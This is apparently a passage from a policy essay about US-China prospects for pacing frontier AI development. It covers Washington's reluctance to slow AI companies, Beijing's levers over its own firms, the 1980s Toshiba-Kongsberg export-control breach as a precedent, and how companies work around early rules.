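The White House answered the September calls for pacing much as Sacks did. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said on Fox News that a company that thought its technology was unsafe could simply stop, and that the government had enough tools to deal with such problems and had used them before. The June order supports him on releases, but the AI company employees who signed the July letter evidently thought the existing tools were not enough (Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

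Trump ruled out using any tool for that purpose. "We will not in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry, he wrote in a September 19 post (quoted in Ma (2026), *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). He called the fear of a superintelligence that threatens humanity a hoax (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*). In the same post, he announced an "AI Force" to respond when AI gets out of control, but gave few details of its mission or authority (Graham (2026), *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*). Ten days later, the White House presented its accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

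Congress was also reluctant to act. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China." Garekar thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

This reluctance is specific to slowing down, as the administration has been quite willing to pressure AI companies for other reasons. In February the Department of War labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on guarantees about how the military could use its models. A government that punishes a company for withholding capabilities is unlikely to enforce a limit on them. Johnson might still accept a treaty that bound Chinese companies, since it would remove his main objection.

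### What Beijing can see and stop

Beijing has less control over its AI companies than Americans often assume, though it has powers that Washington lacks. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which can refuse. But the assessments focus on forbidden content, above all political content, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The 2023 rules on generative AI also exclude models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so Beijing's formal review, like Washington's, isn't triggered by a model that stays inside the company.

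China's government also has informal sources of information and influence:

- It can place people inside companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, and with it the right to name one of three directors.
- It can restrict what staff do. In early 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, officials told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid traveling to the United States.
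- It can interfere with purchases. The Financial Times reported in *China bans tech companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips* (2025) that the internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for one of Nvidia's chips.

If it asked, Beijing could probably find out more about a particular company than Washington could, because American officials have no power to appoint a director of OpenAI. Beijing could also punish the company faster. After the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, China's internet regulator had Didi's app removed from Chinese app stores within days, and fined the company about $1.2 billion a year later.

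But Didi had gone ahead with the listing after the regulator suggested that it wait, and was punished only afterwards. The punishment deterred others, but if a firm broke a ban on dangerous training runs, punishing it afterwards could be too late.

Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. After repeated technical failures, the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model, according to the Financial Times' *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025). DeepSeek cooperated until doing so threatened its model. Because officials encouraged the switch but didn't order it, the case is better evidence of the limits of their influence than of what Beijing could achieve with a direct order.

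China gave a direct command about computing in 2021, when it banned Bitcoin mining. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that July, but was back above 20 percent by September. Much of the mining had apparently gone underground. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, because it needs thousands of advanced chips working together, while miners can spread their machines over many small sites. Still, if Beijing could not find so many power-hungry computers after banning mining, it might also miss a training run.

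Competition gives Chinese developers reasons to test the limits their government sets. In May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent during a price war. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now answers to outside investors. It also took money from state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. The state that is supposed to police the company therefore includes some of its shareholders, and these cities would lose money if inspectors shut down its best project.

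Chinese firms do some of their computing outside China. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases of Hard Drives Abroad* (2025) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data, because their company had rented Nvidia chips there. A Chinese inspector who visited the company's offices would not have found that training run. The US rule of November 2026 may push such work back to China, which would make it easier for Beijing to monitor and harder for Washington.

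China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering" and gave no sign that China would slow down. But White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned at about the same time that AI could threaten the Communist Party. These positions are compatible, because a government that fears losing political control has a strong reason to supervise AI companies closely but may still want them to move quickly. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's attitude. Xi may well be more willing than Trump to regulate AI companies, but neither leader has offered to slow them.

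Beijing is therefore better placed than Washington to punish a company that defies it, so in a bargain the United States would have more reason than China to expect that the other government could end a breach by one of its companies. China would find it easier to notice a breach, because American courts, journalists and state laws reveal more about American companies.

### How allies answered a breach by two companies

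During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members agreed in Paris on a list of restricted goods, and each government was responsible for stopping its own companies from selling them to the bloc. CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics maker Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four machines for milling ship propellers, for about $17 million. The machines could cut along nine axes, far more than CoCom allowed. Their computer controls came from Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model, and the ministry approved the sale. By 1983 the machines were in a Leningrad shipyard.

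In December 1985 a former employee of the Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the sale reported the breach in a letter to CoCom in Paris. Neither government had discovered it. Japan's trade ministry then questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denials. The ministry acted only in the spring of 1987, after the Americans had pressed it with more evidence and newspapers had covered the affair.

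Members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba products. American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track. How much they contributed is disputed, because some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived.

Japan and Norway both punished the companies involved and changed their laws. Japan's ministry barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the parent company's chairman and president resigned. A court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, or about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended sentences. It was too late to prosecute the original sale, so the convictions were for later shipments. Japan's parliament raised the penalties for future offenders. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and passed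 a new export-control law.

The American sanctions that passed in August 1988 were much milder than the Senate's first version. American manufacturers that needed Toshiba's parts had lobbied against a full ban. For three years, the law barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and kept their parent companies out of most federal contracts.

CoCom survived the affair because the United States punished the companies instead of abandoning the agreement. This targeted punishment was possible because Japan and Norway could plausibly present the sale as involuntary defection. Both governments prosecuted people, changed their laws and helped to establish the facts, which was the best evidence that they had not meant to allow the breach.

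The case is less encouraging about prevention. State ownership did not stop Kongsberg, so Beijing's stakes in Chinese companies may not guarantee their obedience. The fine was about a thousandth of the contract's value, too small to deter anyone. Toshiba feared losing the American market, where it sold more than $2 billion worth of goods a year. The United States and China have less of this leverage over each other's AI companies. For example, OpenAI already keeps Chinese users out, so it would lose little if Beijing banned its models.

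More than seven years passed between the contract and the American sanctions. Chinese AI models trail American ones by about seven months, so governments would have to investigate an AI breach far more quickly for the punishment to matter.

The employee who wrote to Paris had somewhere to report the sale besides the government that had approved it, and that government had to respond when CoCom asked questions. An AI agreement could be improved at little expense by giving employees a similar international office to contact and protecting those who use it. An American engineer might take that risk, but the danger would be much greater for a Chinese engineer whom officials have already told not to travel.

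### Agreeing before companies find a way around

It may be better to agree on rules early if companies learn to work around them. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, makes this argument in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest. He starts from the failure of American tariffs and export controls to pull companies out of China. Between 2017 and 2024, China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as companies moved orders to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico. Of the Japanese multinationals operating in China between 2012 and 2022, 81 percent took at least one step to reduce their risk there, but no more than 20 percent decoupled from China.

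Andrade thinks AI still differs from trade because so few organizations matter. He counts about two dozen frontier laboratories in both countries, compared with 50,000 exporters, and governments can call in the heads of two dozen laboratories by name. He expects this to become harder as companies sell abroad and release more open-weight models, and believes a rule agreed now would bind but one agreed in five years might not.

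The trade figures show convincingly that companies adapt to rules that cost them money. They are weaker evidence on whether an early rule would have held, since none of the tariffs was early. Having only a few companies to regulate is not enough to make a rule hold. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg were among the very few companies able to make such equipment, yet they got around CoCom's three-decade-old rules and sold it with one false description on a form.

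Andrade's window may be narrower than he supposes, because Chinese AI companies have also begun to find workarounds. They rent chips abroad, and at least one has moved. Manus, which makes AI agents, shifted its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to the American company Meta. China's commerce ministry did not announce a review until January 2026.

He suggests that American and Chinese engineers first agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, because no company can avoid a technical standard when it ships a product. That is true of models a company wants to sell, but a standard wouldn't help with models it keeps to itself, since his proposal would test models before release.

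An early limit also weakens quickly. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a fixed cap on training would allow models that originally needed eight times as much computing power after two years, and 64 times as much after four. The governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and their companies could lobby against each reduction.

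Reporting rules stay useful for longer, because it helps to know which companies are running large training projects even when nobody is sure which ones are dangerous. They are also easiest to introduce while only a few companies can afford such projects. The United States had such a rule between 2023 and 2025, but it was based on an executive order, so the next president could cancel it in a day. A rule that Beijing was meant to rely on would need to be written into law.
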